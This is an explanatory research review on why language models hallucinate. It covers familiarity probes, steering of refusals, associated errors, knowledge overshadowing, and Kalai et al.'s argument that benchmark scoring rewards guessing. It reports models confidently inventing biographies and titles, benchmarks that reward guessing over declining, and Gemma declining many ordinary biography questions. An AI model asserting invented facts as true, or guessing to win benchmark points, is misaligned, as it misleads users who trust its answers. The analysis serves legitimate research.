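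The effective number of active neurons is 1 divided by the concentration. Four equally active neurons have a concentration of 0.25, so the effective number is 4. If their activities are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the concentration is 0.58 and the effective number falls to 1.7. Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the shares, a similar measure, and reported whichever worked better in each model.

Both methods also used the best-performing layer, which inflates the scores. With randomly shuffled labels, the same procedure still reached an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.74 in one run out of twenty. But the real scores were far higher, and they still averaged above 0.92 when Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half.

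### Familiarity and accuracy in larger models

To measure accuracy, Brzezinka had each model answer every question five times, with some randomness, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the answers about famous athletes. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed. Under the strict standard, some answers failed only because they hit a length limit. A more lenient standard allowed cut-off answers and harmless omissions, but not invented major achievements.

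| Model | Famous vs. invented names, activation spread (AUROC) | Famous vs. invented names, probe (AUROC) | Fully correct athletes out of 42, strict | Fully correct athletes out of 42, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model's activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, yet under the strict standard the model did not get all five answers right for any athlete. Requiring five right answers makes the models look worse than a single question would. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly would pass for only 33% of athletes (0.8⁵). Larger models still do much better under both standards.

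The small models often identified the athlete correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship title that Lewandowski never won. The 4.5B model credited the sprinter Ewa Swoboda with a European indoor title in 2018, a year without European indoor championships. These inventions are profile-consistent, since famous athletes do win titles. The strict judge accepted the answer about Swoboda and the lenient one rejected it, so the strict counts contain errors in both directions.

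Invented names may contain unusual combinations of letters, which a model could detect without knowing who is famous. To test this, Brzezinka compared famous athletes with obscure real ones. Activation spread separated these two groups just as well (0.97–1.00), but it separated obscure real names from invented ones much less well (0.70–0.82). Spelling may therefore contribute to the main result but cannot explain most of it.

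The test in the table, telling famous athletes from invented ones, is too easy to show whether familiarity keeps improving with model size. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka's follow-up, used 240 invented names and 1,200 real Polish people and cities, whose Wikipedia pages ranged from almost unread to very popular. In Bielik, the correlation between a probe's familiarity score and page views rose from 0.35 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest. Familiarity did improve with size, but models could recognize the most famous names well before they could describe them reliably.

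Further training on Polish text improved this finer sense of familiarity more than increasing model size did. It raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 in a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In Alibaba's Qwen3, the correlation was only 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.11 at 14 billion. The results fit the idea that familiarity depends on how often a name appears in a model's training data.

Accuracy also rose with popularity. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* reports that the largest Bielik model answered questions about the least viewed tenth of real names correctly 6% of the time, compared with 68% for the most viewed tenth.

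### Why familiarity does not reveal errors about famous athletes

Brzezinka took one reading per question, before the model gave its five answers. Some of those answers could be right and others wrong, so the reading can't be used to identify which of the five are right. At best, it could predict which athletes the model is more likely to get wrong.

Brzezinka tested this on the 42 famous athletes by comparing those with five correct answers under the lenient standard to the others. For this test, Brzezinka trained the probe on correctness instead of fame.

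| Model | Athletes with errors / fully correct | Activation spread | Probe | Probe with labels shuffled once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 36 / 6 | 0.829 | 0.681 | 0.806 |
| 4.5B | 26 / 16 | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.675 |
| 7B | 18 / 24 | 0.748 | 0.706 | 0.819 |
| 11B | 9 / 33 | 0.681 | 0.929 | 0.744 |

In the 1.5B and 7B models, the probe did worse with the real labels than with shuffled ones. It scored 0.929 in the largest model, but that score depends on only nine athletes with errors. In that model, activation spread did no better than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its first word. With so few athletes, the study neither establishes nor rules out a signal of correctness.

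This is plausible because a famous person's name can appear constantly in training text while a particular fact about them, such as the name of Will Smith's mother, rarely does.

### Repeated sampling

Another way to look for errors is to compare several answers to the same question. Brzezinka had Claude Sonnet 5 group each set of five answers by meaning, then calculated their semantic entropy:

H = −Σ qₖ log qₖ

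where qₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all five mean the same thing, H is 0. If three agree and the other two form a second group, H is 0.67 with natural logarithms. Higher values mean less consistent answers.

Semantic entropy was worse than activation spread at separating famous from invented athletes, with an AUROC of 0.71–0.83. But it reached 0.78–0.87 at separating athletes the model got fully right from the rest, and Brzezinka concludes that repeated sampling detects errors where activation spread fails. The two error-detection results are not comparable, because activation spread was tested on only the 42 famous athletes and semantic entropy on all 126.

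Including unfamiliar names makes the task much easier. Suppose a signal separates the 42 famous athletes perfectly from the other 84 but contains no information about which famous athletes the model gets wrong. If all 84 unfamiliar names count as errors, and the model also makes errors about w famous athletes, the signal's AUROC is

(84 + w/2) / (84 + w)

The unfamiliar names all rank correctly, and the w famous ones rank correctly half the time by chance. Using the strict counts gives these values:

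| Model | Famous athletes with errors (w) | AUROC from familiarity alone, calculated | AUROC from semantic entropy, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5B | 40 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 7B | 32 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 11B | 23 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

A perfect familiarity signal would therefore score higher than semantic entropy without detecting any errors about famous athletes. Repeated sampling may still help, but this test does not show that it does. The follow-up is a somewhat better comparison because it leaves out invented names. For the largest Bielik model, semantic entropy scored 0.805 and the familiarity probe 0.764, a difference that could be due to chance.

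Average semantic entropy for famous athletes fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest, so the largest model gave more consistent answers. Consistent answers can still be wrong. If a model invents the same title five times, its semantic entropy is zero even though every answer is false.

### Two refusals in 2,520 answers

The four Bielik models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 of them about obscure or invented ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified two as refusals and one as hedged. Both refusals came from the largest model, one about an obscure athlete and the other about an invented one. In all other cases the models wrote confident descriptions, including of invented athletes.

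Bielik therefore seems to answer by default, like Qwen3-1.7B in Kazei's study. In the Karpathy answer, recognizing the name led to an invented title by suppressing a refusal, but this is probably not what happened in the Lewandowski answer.

The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals but did not prevent them. Given the same questions, Google's Gemma 4 12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. A smaller Gemma 4 model did not decline all five times for any athlete. The difference between Gemma 4 12B and Bielik probably comes from post-training, though Brzezinka did not test this by training a model differently.

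Brzezinka worked alone, studied one language and relied on Claude models to judge the answers, group them and count refusals. A weakness in Claude's knowledge of Polish sport could have affected all three tasks. In the follow-up, GPT-5.2 judged 960 of the answers again and agreed with Claude on 89.8%. It was much less likely than Claude to accept Gemma's refusals as correct, which shows how much a score can depend on how the judge treats refusals.

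### Steering Gemma 4 toward and away from familiarity

Only Gemma 4 12B declined to answer often enough for Brzezinka to test whether changing the familiarity signal changes refusals. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* steered the model using the average difference between its representations of famous athletes and those of obscure and invented ones.

Making famous athletes seem unfamiliar to Gemma raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Making obscure and invented athletes seem familiar lowered refusals from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random patterns of the same size never produced a refusal, though at high strengths they made the output unusable. Changing this signal changes whether Gemma answers, but does not give it any facts it lacks.

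The intervention was much stronger than needed to test the model's ordinary behavior. Brzezinka altered every token position, including those in the answer, and tested the same athletes used to find the pattern. The study did not include the swap of naturally occurring values that Che and Li used on Gemma 2. Gemma's unaltered activity does provide some evidence, since the seven famous athletes the model consistently declined to describe were mostly ones its activation spread marked as less familiar (AUROC 0.955).

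Factors other than familiarity also influence Gemma's refusals. In the follow-up's larger set of names, it declined 52–64% of the time for real people, depending on profession, but only 3% for cities. Its developers may have trained it to be especially careful with biographies. Nobody has tested whether steering could make Bielik decline.

### NameRank and models that always write a biography

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer, even when the prompt allows it. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, organizations, works and tools. The prompt gave each name with a short description and told the model to reply "unknown" if it did not recognize the subject. Some models often replied "unknown", while others always wrote a confident biography.

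From these answers, Li and Shi calculated a score called NameRank:

NameRank = models that recognize the subject / 36

NameRank counts a model as recognizing the subject if its answer contains at least one specific, true fact that it could not have guessed from the description. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judges whether it does. Andrej Karpathy scored 0.86, meaning that 31 of the 36 models recognized him. But a model that gives one such fact could still invent a paper in the next sentence. NameRank measures recognition, much like the familiarity signal in Bielik, and is a poor measure of how accurate the rest of an answer is.

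Invented people and products scored about 0.01, but a refusal and an invented biography both count as zero, so the score doesn't show how often the models declined. Li and Shi also asked about 258 real news events from 2021 to 2023. For the least viewed tenth, models recognized the event 61% of the time, declined 12% of the time, and answered without giving any specific fact that the judge could confirm 27% of the time. That last share was about 4% for the most viewed tenth.

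Asking a model how well it knows a subject is not a reliable substitute for checking its answers. When Li and Shi had three models choose which of two subjects they knew more about, their choices closely followed how many of the 36 models recognized each subject. Among subjects a model knew, its choices were almost uncorrelated with how well it had described them. This comparison is rough because it used one answer per subject and the scores depended on which facts the reference text included. Still, the models seem to have judged a subject's fame better than their own knowledge of it.

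### Claiming to recognize made-up names

In the same experiment, the three models chose a fictional name over one they knew in only one of 684 pairs. Judging a name on its own seems harder. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three recent models the names of 995 public figures and made-up names matched to them by region and gender. They asked each model whether it knew of a specific real person with exactly that name and told it not to guess.

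| Model | Public figures recognized | Made-up names recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% |

Some of these claims may be true, because a made-up name can still belong to a less prominent person whom the model has read about, even though Wang and Song removed the names of well-known people. The percentages are therefore upper limits on false recognition. They also show a trade-off, since the model that claimed to know the fewest made-up names also recognized the fewest public figures.

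A second experiment shows more directly that recognizing a name can make a model less likely to decline to answer. Wang and Song gave the models short texts about a person's ordinary activities and asked them to name the person's occupation using only the text. One text said that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden. The right answer was "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna answered that she worked in entertainment.

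Despite an instruction to use only the text, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation for 17% of the public figures. It did so for none of the made-up names in the same texts, and the other two models never did so. Across occupation, age and country, 98.6% of the answers Luna gave instead of declining were true of the famous person, so it was recalling real information, not inventing facts. In Wang and Song's test, adding a reminder that the person might only share a public figure's name eliminated these answers.

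## Barack Obama and Chicago: errors that fit the subject and errors made from nothing

A model that recognizes Barack Obama links his name strongly with Chicago, which can lead to a right or a wrong answer depending on the question. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, the link correctly completes "Barack Obama studied in the city of" but gives a wrong birthplace for "Barack Obama was born in the city of", since he was born in Honolulu. The example is slightly mistaken, because Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and later worked and taught law in Chicago. "Barack Obama worked in the city of" would make the same point correctly.

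For Brenda Johnston, a name the model has learned nothing about, it gives the birthplace as Portland, which would be plausible for almost any American. The Chicago answer for Obama is an associated error, which depends strongly on the model's learned associations with the subject. The Portland answer is an unassociated error, which depends little on the subject and mostly on the form of the question.

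### Blocking attention from the name

The sentences about Obama and Johnston are only illustrations. For the experiment, Cheang and colleagues used Wikidata to build 12,293 unfinished sentences about people, each to be completed with the person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They gave these to versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had been pretrained but not post-trained.

For each wrong answer, they ran the model again with attention from the subject's name blocked, so that information about the person could not reach the end of the sentence. If the prediction hardly changed, the model had made little use of the name. They measured the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

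JSD = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability of the next token x before blocking, Q(x) is its probability after blocking, and M(x) is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

An example with invented numbers and only three possible cities shows how this works. Blocking the name makes the two sentences effectively the same, so the last column applies to both.

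| Next word | Obama | Johnston | Name blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| New York | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Portland | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| JSD from the blocked version | 0.278 | 0.002 | |

The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Errors above it counted as associated and the rest as unassociated.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
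| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors therefore made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. The threshold is strict, and a lower one would raise both shares. Many correct answers fall below their own average, so an error can rely on the name as much as some correct answers do and still count as unassociated.

The test also measures dependence on the name, which is not the same as knowledge of the person. A model that had never encountered Brenda Johnston might still guess an English first name for her father from her surname, and blocking would remove that clue.

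Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created such associations on purpose in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, linked surnames to attributes such as birth city with varying reliability, and trained small models on the profiles. The more reliably a surname predicted the attribute, the worse standard methods became at detecting the models' errors. If 90% of the people with a surname were born in the same city, a model that guesses from the surname will be about 90% confident for all of them, including the 10% for whom the guess is wrong, so its confidence can't be used to tell the wrong guesses from the right ones.

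### Popular and obscure subjects

Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. These are Llama's results for the lowest and highest groups:

| Popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1/95, or about 1% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% | 14/48, or about 29% |

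Llama made half as many errors about popular subjects as about obscure ones, but about 14 times as many associated errors. Even so, 34 of every 48 errors about popular subjects were unassociated. A model can identify a famous person and still guess the name of that person's mother, much as it would for an obscure person.

Cheang and colleagues suggest that associated errors may be a substantial portion of the errors people encounter, because people often ask about well-known subjects. A 29% share supports that claim, but it does not support saying that most errors are of this kind.

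Associated errors matter more if other errors are easy to remove. Suppose a program deleted every unassociated error and nothing else. Of 100 answers about popular subjects, 66 would remain, and 14 of those (21%) would be wrong. Of 100 answers about obscure subjects, 6 would remain, and 1 (17%) would be wrong. The 17% is rough because it is based on rounded percentages, but a subject's popularity would probably be of little help in deciding which of the remaining answers to trust.

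### Why associated errors are harder to detect

Inside the model, associated errors resemble correct answers. Cheang and colleagues compared the representations at the end of the sentence using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. By layer 25 of Llama, similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, because each representation carried information about a different person. It was still about 0.5 among unassociated errors. Their representations had received less information from the name, so they mostly reflected the shared wording of the questions, a pattern that a probe can learn.

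The researchers tested several signals on their ability to separate each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC:

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the sentence | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
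| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The answer's probability did not help identify associated errors, and for Mistral it was slightly worse than chance. The strict threshold may contribute to this, since it selects errors that rely on the name more than the average correct answer does. Repeated sampling, which Brzezinka's test on Polish athletes could not properly assess, helped only a little.

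A probe with an AUROC of 0.69 would have limited practical use. At a cutoff of 0.5, Llama's best probe caught 60% of associated errors but flagged 32% of correct answers. If those rates held for popular subjects, the probe would catch about 8 of the 14 associated errors in every 100 answers and wrongly flag about 17 of the 52 correct ones. A separate probe for unassociated errors caught 87% of them and flagged 7.5% of correct answers.

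Larger models show a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues put questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, to GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models. To estimate how strongly each question was associated with the model's answer, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles mentioning both by the number mentioning either. The stronger the association, the more confident the models were and the more often they repeated the same answer in ten attempts. Right answers tend to be closely associated with the question, which could explain part of that rise. But methods for detecting errors in the two smaller models also worked less well as the association grew, and most were barely better than chance for the most strongly associated answers.

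This evidence comes from more capable models than Llama 3 8B, but it is less direct because Wang and colleagues counted shared articles and did not intervene on the models.

### Training a model to decline

Training a model to decline questions worked far better for unassociated errors than for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. They tested it on 200 new questions of each type. It declined 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones.

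It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it was no more likely to decline where it had made an associated error than where it had been right. Training on associated errors instead hardly helped, since the model then declined 33% of the questions it had answered with associated errors and 23.5% of those it had answered with unassociated ones.

Applying the rates from the first kind of training to 100 questions about popular subjects gives a sense of the result:

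| Original answer | Before training | Now declined | Still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 15 | 37 |
| Associated error | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Unassociated error | 34 | 28 | 6 |

The share of wrong answers would fall from 48% to about 30% (16 of 53), but associated errors would rise from 29% of errors to about 62%. This calculation assumes that refusal rates are the same for popular and obscure subjects, which the experiment did not test. It suggests that training a model to decline to answer could reduce its errors about famous people but increase the share of those errors that resemble the Chicago answer.

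Wang and colleagues found a similar limit with their invented people. The more reliably surnames predicted attributes, the less often trained models declined to answer questions about people they had never seen. This held for models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

The Llama result comes from a small model given brief extra training on 2,000 examples, and more varied training might work better. The prompts were single unfinished sentences, which left no room for reasoning and, before the extra training, little to prompt a refusal. A long biography or a conversation might produce a different mix of errors.

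### Whether an error fits the subject and what causes it

Profile-consistent inventions, such as the novel credited to Andy Weir, overlap only partly with associated errors. An informed reader can judge whether an invention fits its subject, but finding out whether an error is associated requires intervening on the model.

A wrong answer can depend on the subject's name without fitting the subject. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked which company had developed the iISO flash shoe, a mount that attaches a flash to a camera, and a model answered Nike. Nike does not fit the product, but the word "shoe" probably produced the answer, so blocking the product's name would probably change it. Conversely, a model might give New York as the birthplace of an American politician because it gives New York for almost everyone, and that answer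 would fit without depending on the politician's name.

| | Fits the subject | Does not fit the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the subject | Chicago as Obama's birthplace | Nike as the maker of the iISO flash shoe |
| Depends little on the subject | New York as an American politician's birthplace | New York as a Polish politician's birthplace |

Nobody has run the blocking test on these four answers, so their places in the table are only likely.

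Whether the content of a wrong answer counts as plausible also depends on the rule used. When asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, one model answered "Salomon Menuhin" instead of Moshe Menuhin. The invented name fits the violinist's profile because it has the right surname and a traditional Jewish first name. Lu and colleagues counted it as implausible because they accepted a wrong answer as plausible only if it named something that exists, and no publicly known person has that name.

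Some kinds of question invite plausible inventions more than others. Lu and colleagues tested how well a single formula could turn a model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer:

o = Ws + b

where s represents the subject, o represents the answer, and W and b are the same for every subject. The formula worked well for the country of a landmark and less well for the father of a person. They then asked four models 3,000 questions about made-up subjects. The better the formula worked for a kind of question, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

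One possible reason is that such a formula gives an answer for any name, even the name of a landmark that doesn't exist. The evidence is only a correlation across 15 kinds of question, but it is a reason not to assume that results for parents, spouses and birth dates also hold for birthplaces or employers.

The false answer about Andrej Karpathy is profile-consistent, but it may not be an associated error. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku showed why the model did not decline, but not how much its choice of the ImageNet paper depended on Karpathy's name. A simple check would be to ask Haiku to name a paper by each of many other researchers. If it often named the same paper, even for people outside deep learning, its choice would depend more on the question than on Karpathy's name. This needs no access to a model's internals, so it would also work on commercial chatbots.

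### Where the right answer ranks

A model that gives a confident wrong answer may still have the right one among its other predictions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether it did. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. They then ranked every possible first token by probability and found the rank of the one that began the right answer.

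They used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that mostly concern common facts, and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects.

| Model | Questions | Median rank of the right answer | In the top 5 | Below the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 46% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | PopQA | 42 | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 56% | 6% |
| Qwen3 8B | PopQA | 16 | 28% | 19% |

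On common facts, the right answer was often among the leading alternatives, as might happen if the model had stored the fact but a stronger association won out. On obscure facts, it was usually much further down, as might happen if the model had not stored the fact. But this compares two sets of questions, not popular and obscure subjects within one set. People wrote the TriviaQA questions and often included several clues, whereas a program generated the PopQA questions from short templates.

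A high rank for the right token also does not mean that the model nearly gave the right answer. In Mistral, the chosen token's score was on average 9.79 higher than the right token's. Since probabilities depend exponentially on these scores, a gap of that size makes the wrong token about 18,000 (e^9.79) times as likely as the right one. Even when the right token ranked between second and fifth, the median gap was at least 4.5, a factor of about 90. Huang and colleagues conclude that confident errors are not near misses, which is true of the probabilities, although the ranks for common facts might suggest otherwise.

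They also sorted a sample of 500 human-checked errors by content. About 44% named something closely related to the right answer, such as Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. Another 32% gave a more prominent or typical example, such as Saskatoon, the largest city in Saskatchewan, instead of Regina, its capital. In 15%, the model confused contemporaries. The remaining 9% were mostly plausible numbers or similar-sounding names. Most of these errors fit the question well, but nobody can tell how many were associated without an intervention.

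Confidence is also an unreliable sign of an associated error. Cheang and colleagues found that the pretrained Llama had low confidence in its unassociated errors because it spread its probability over many possible names. Post-training can change this. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues counted 38 to 104 confident errors per pretrained model on 22,267 questions, and 560 to 2,061 for the post-trained versions of the same models. On PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects with low to middling page views. A chatbot may therefore be as confident about Brenda Johnston's birthplace as about Obama's, and the AUROC of 0.86 for detecting Llama's unassociated errors by probability may not carry over to chatbots.

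### Knowledge overshadowing

Errors like the Chicago birthplace can also be described as the result of ignoring part of the question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists. Its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. The model had followed "AI scientists" and ignored "female". The researchers call this overshadowing and define it as

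p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

where A and B are two conditions in the question and y is the answer. Adding B makes almost no difference.

This definition can cover both errors that Cheang and colleagues use as illustrations. With Obama, the name overshadows "born", so the model names a city linked to him for another reason. With Johnston, "born in the city of" overshadows the name, so the model gives a common birthplace. This is an interpretation, since neither team tested the other's examples.

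Zhang and colleagues tested whether unbalanced training text causes overshadowing by training models further on artificial facts, with 10 to 100 times as many examples of one condition as of another. They measured how often a question with the rarer condition got the common condition's answer, relative to how often the model recalled that answer correctly. For questions about where an event took place, this rate in Llama 2 7B rose from 51% at a ratio of 10 to 1 to 74% at 100 to 1. For questions containing "not", it rose from 73% to 83%. Larger models generally did worse.

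A later study by some of the same researchers, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, adds that models more easily ignore a condition when it makes up a small part of the prompt. One model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un. Only "singer", one of the prompt's seven tokens by the study's count, rules him out. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box no chance of being alive, but gave it a 50% chance when the word "dead" appeared in a longer description.

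The study also has an example of the reverse of the Karpathy error, in which part of a title led to somebody else's famous name. When asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. These are single examples, and because the training text of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 is private, nobody outside the companies can check whether frequency caused the errors.

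*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* proposes a remedy in which a program hides the overshadowed word and compares the model's predictions with and without it. For example, a model might give Chicago a probability of 0.60 as Obama's birthplace and Honolulu 0.30, but 0.80 and 0.05 when "born" is hidden. Including "born" multiplies Chicago's probability by 0.75 and Honolulu's by 6, so the program would choose Honolulu. On the study's own test, this method raised the share of exactly correct answers from 20.8% to 46.8% for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. It can only choose an answer that already has a fairly high probability, so it could correct Obama's birthplace but would not find Brenda Johnston's.

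## Adam Kalai's dissertation title: why training and scoring reward a guess

A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston could answer "I don't know" instead of naming Portland. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes such guesses hard to avoid for some kinds of fact, and that the usual way of scoring models gives developers little reason to remove them. The paper's main examples are questions about Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI.

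### Three false titles and three false birthdays

In May 2025 the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. None of them searched the web.

| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |
| GPT-4o | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
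| DeepSeek R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |

The question did not mention a field, but all three false titles suit a machine learning researcher. The models had probably linked Kalai's name to his subject and invented titles to match. GPT-4o also gave the right university and a year that was off by one.

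The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn. A model can use a person's field to invent a likely dissertation title, but it can't work out a birthday from other facts about the person.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Models rarely misspell common words, because spelling follows patterns that appear throughout their training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model trained on a million of them still has no basis for inferring the next one. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary.

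Their proof begins with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. Suppose half of the statements in a test come from the training text and half are random errors. Then

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid responses to a question and E is the number of false ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is tiny. If the model has never seen a person's birthday, the right date looks like any other. It will misjudge nearly half of the statements, and nearly every date it gives will be false.

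The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability a model gives to the responses it rates above the cutoff and how often those responses occur in the training text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict the text badly and have a large δ. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, which also pushes the model toward answering as often as people do in the text.

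For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, each a question with a response, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The important term is s, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N.

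The bound holds when each question has one right answer, which can be written only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the answers to other questions. The training text must also contain no errors, and the model must later receive the same kinds of questions, in the same proportions, as appear in that text.

Suppose a text contains a billion birthday statements. Of these, 800 million repeat the birthdays of well-known people, and 200 million each give a birthday that appears nowhere else. Then s is 0.2, while 2/m (here 2/364) and the third term are each about 0.005. A well-calibrated model will therefore give a false birthday at least 19% of the time. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90 and the bound would be uninformative.

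The share of facts seen only once predicts errors because it estimates how often a model will meet a fact that the text never states. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of a sample consists of things that occur only once, the chance that the next item will be completely new is also about 20%. The errors that the bound guarantees are therefore mostly about unstated facts, since a model with a perfect memory would get the facts it saw once right. Real models also forget facts they have seen once, which adds further errors.

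Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate to about s, which is close to the bound. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had proved an earlier version of the bound that did not include questions or the option of declining.

### A famous name and a rare fact

The bound depends on how often the text answers a question, not on how often it mentions a name. If a million documents mention an actor but only one gives the street where she grew up, that street counts toward s as much as the birthday of a retired postman whose only mention is an obituary.

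Fame still helps models get often-repeated facts right. Kalai and colleagues note that models seldom get Einstein's birthday or dissertation title wrong, since both appear in many places. But Einstein's dissertation is itself famous, and few people mention the dissertations of most well-known researchers.

The theorem gives an average over many questions, so it cannot explain why the three chatbots failed on this one. Kalai's dissertation title probably appears several times in the library catalogs and reference lists in training text, so the models may have stored it but failed to retrieve it.

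The theorem also doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered about Karpathy but declined to answer about Batson. The mathematics treats names only as labels, so a name's familiarity has no effect by itself. The bound explains why a pretrained model guesses about both people, and the difference in Haiku's responses must come from later training.

### What a guess is worth on a test

Post-training could in principle remove the guesses, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does not, because developers want high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. On 100 questions where a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns about 10 points on average and declining earns none. Even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns a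 higher average score than a refusal.

The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

The remedy they propose is a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's chance of being right is p, the average score of an answer is

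p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 by mistake, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) The table shows the average score of an answer, compared with zero for declining.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
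| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

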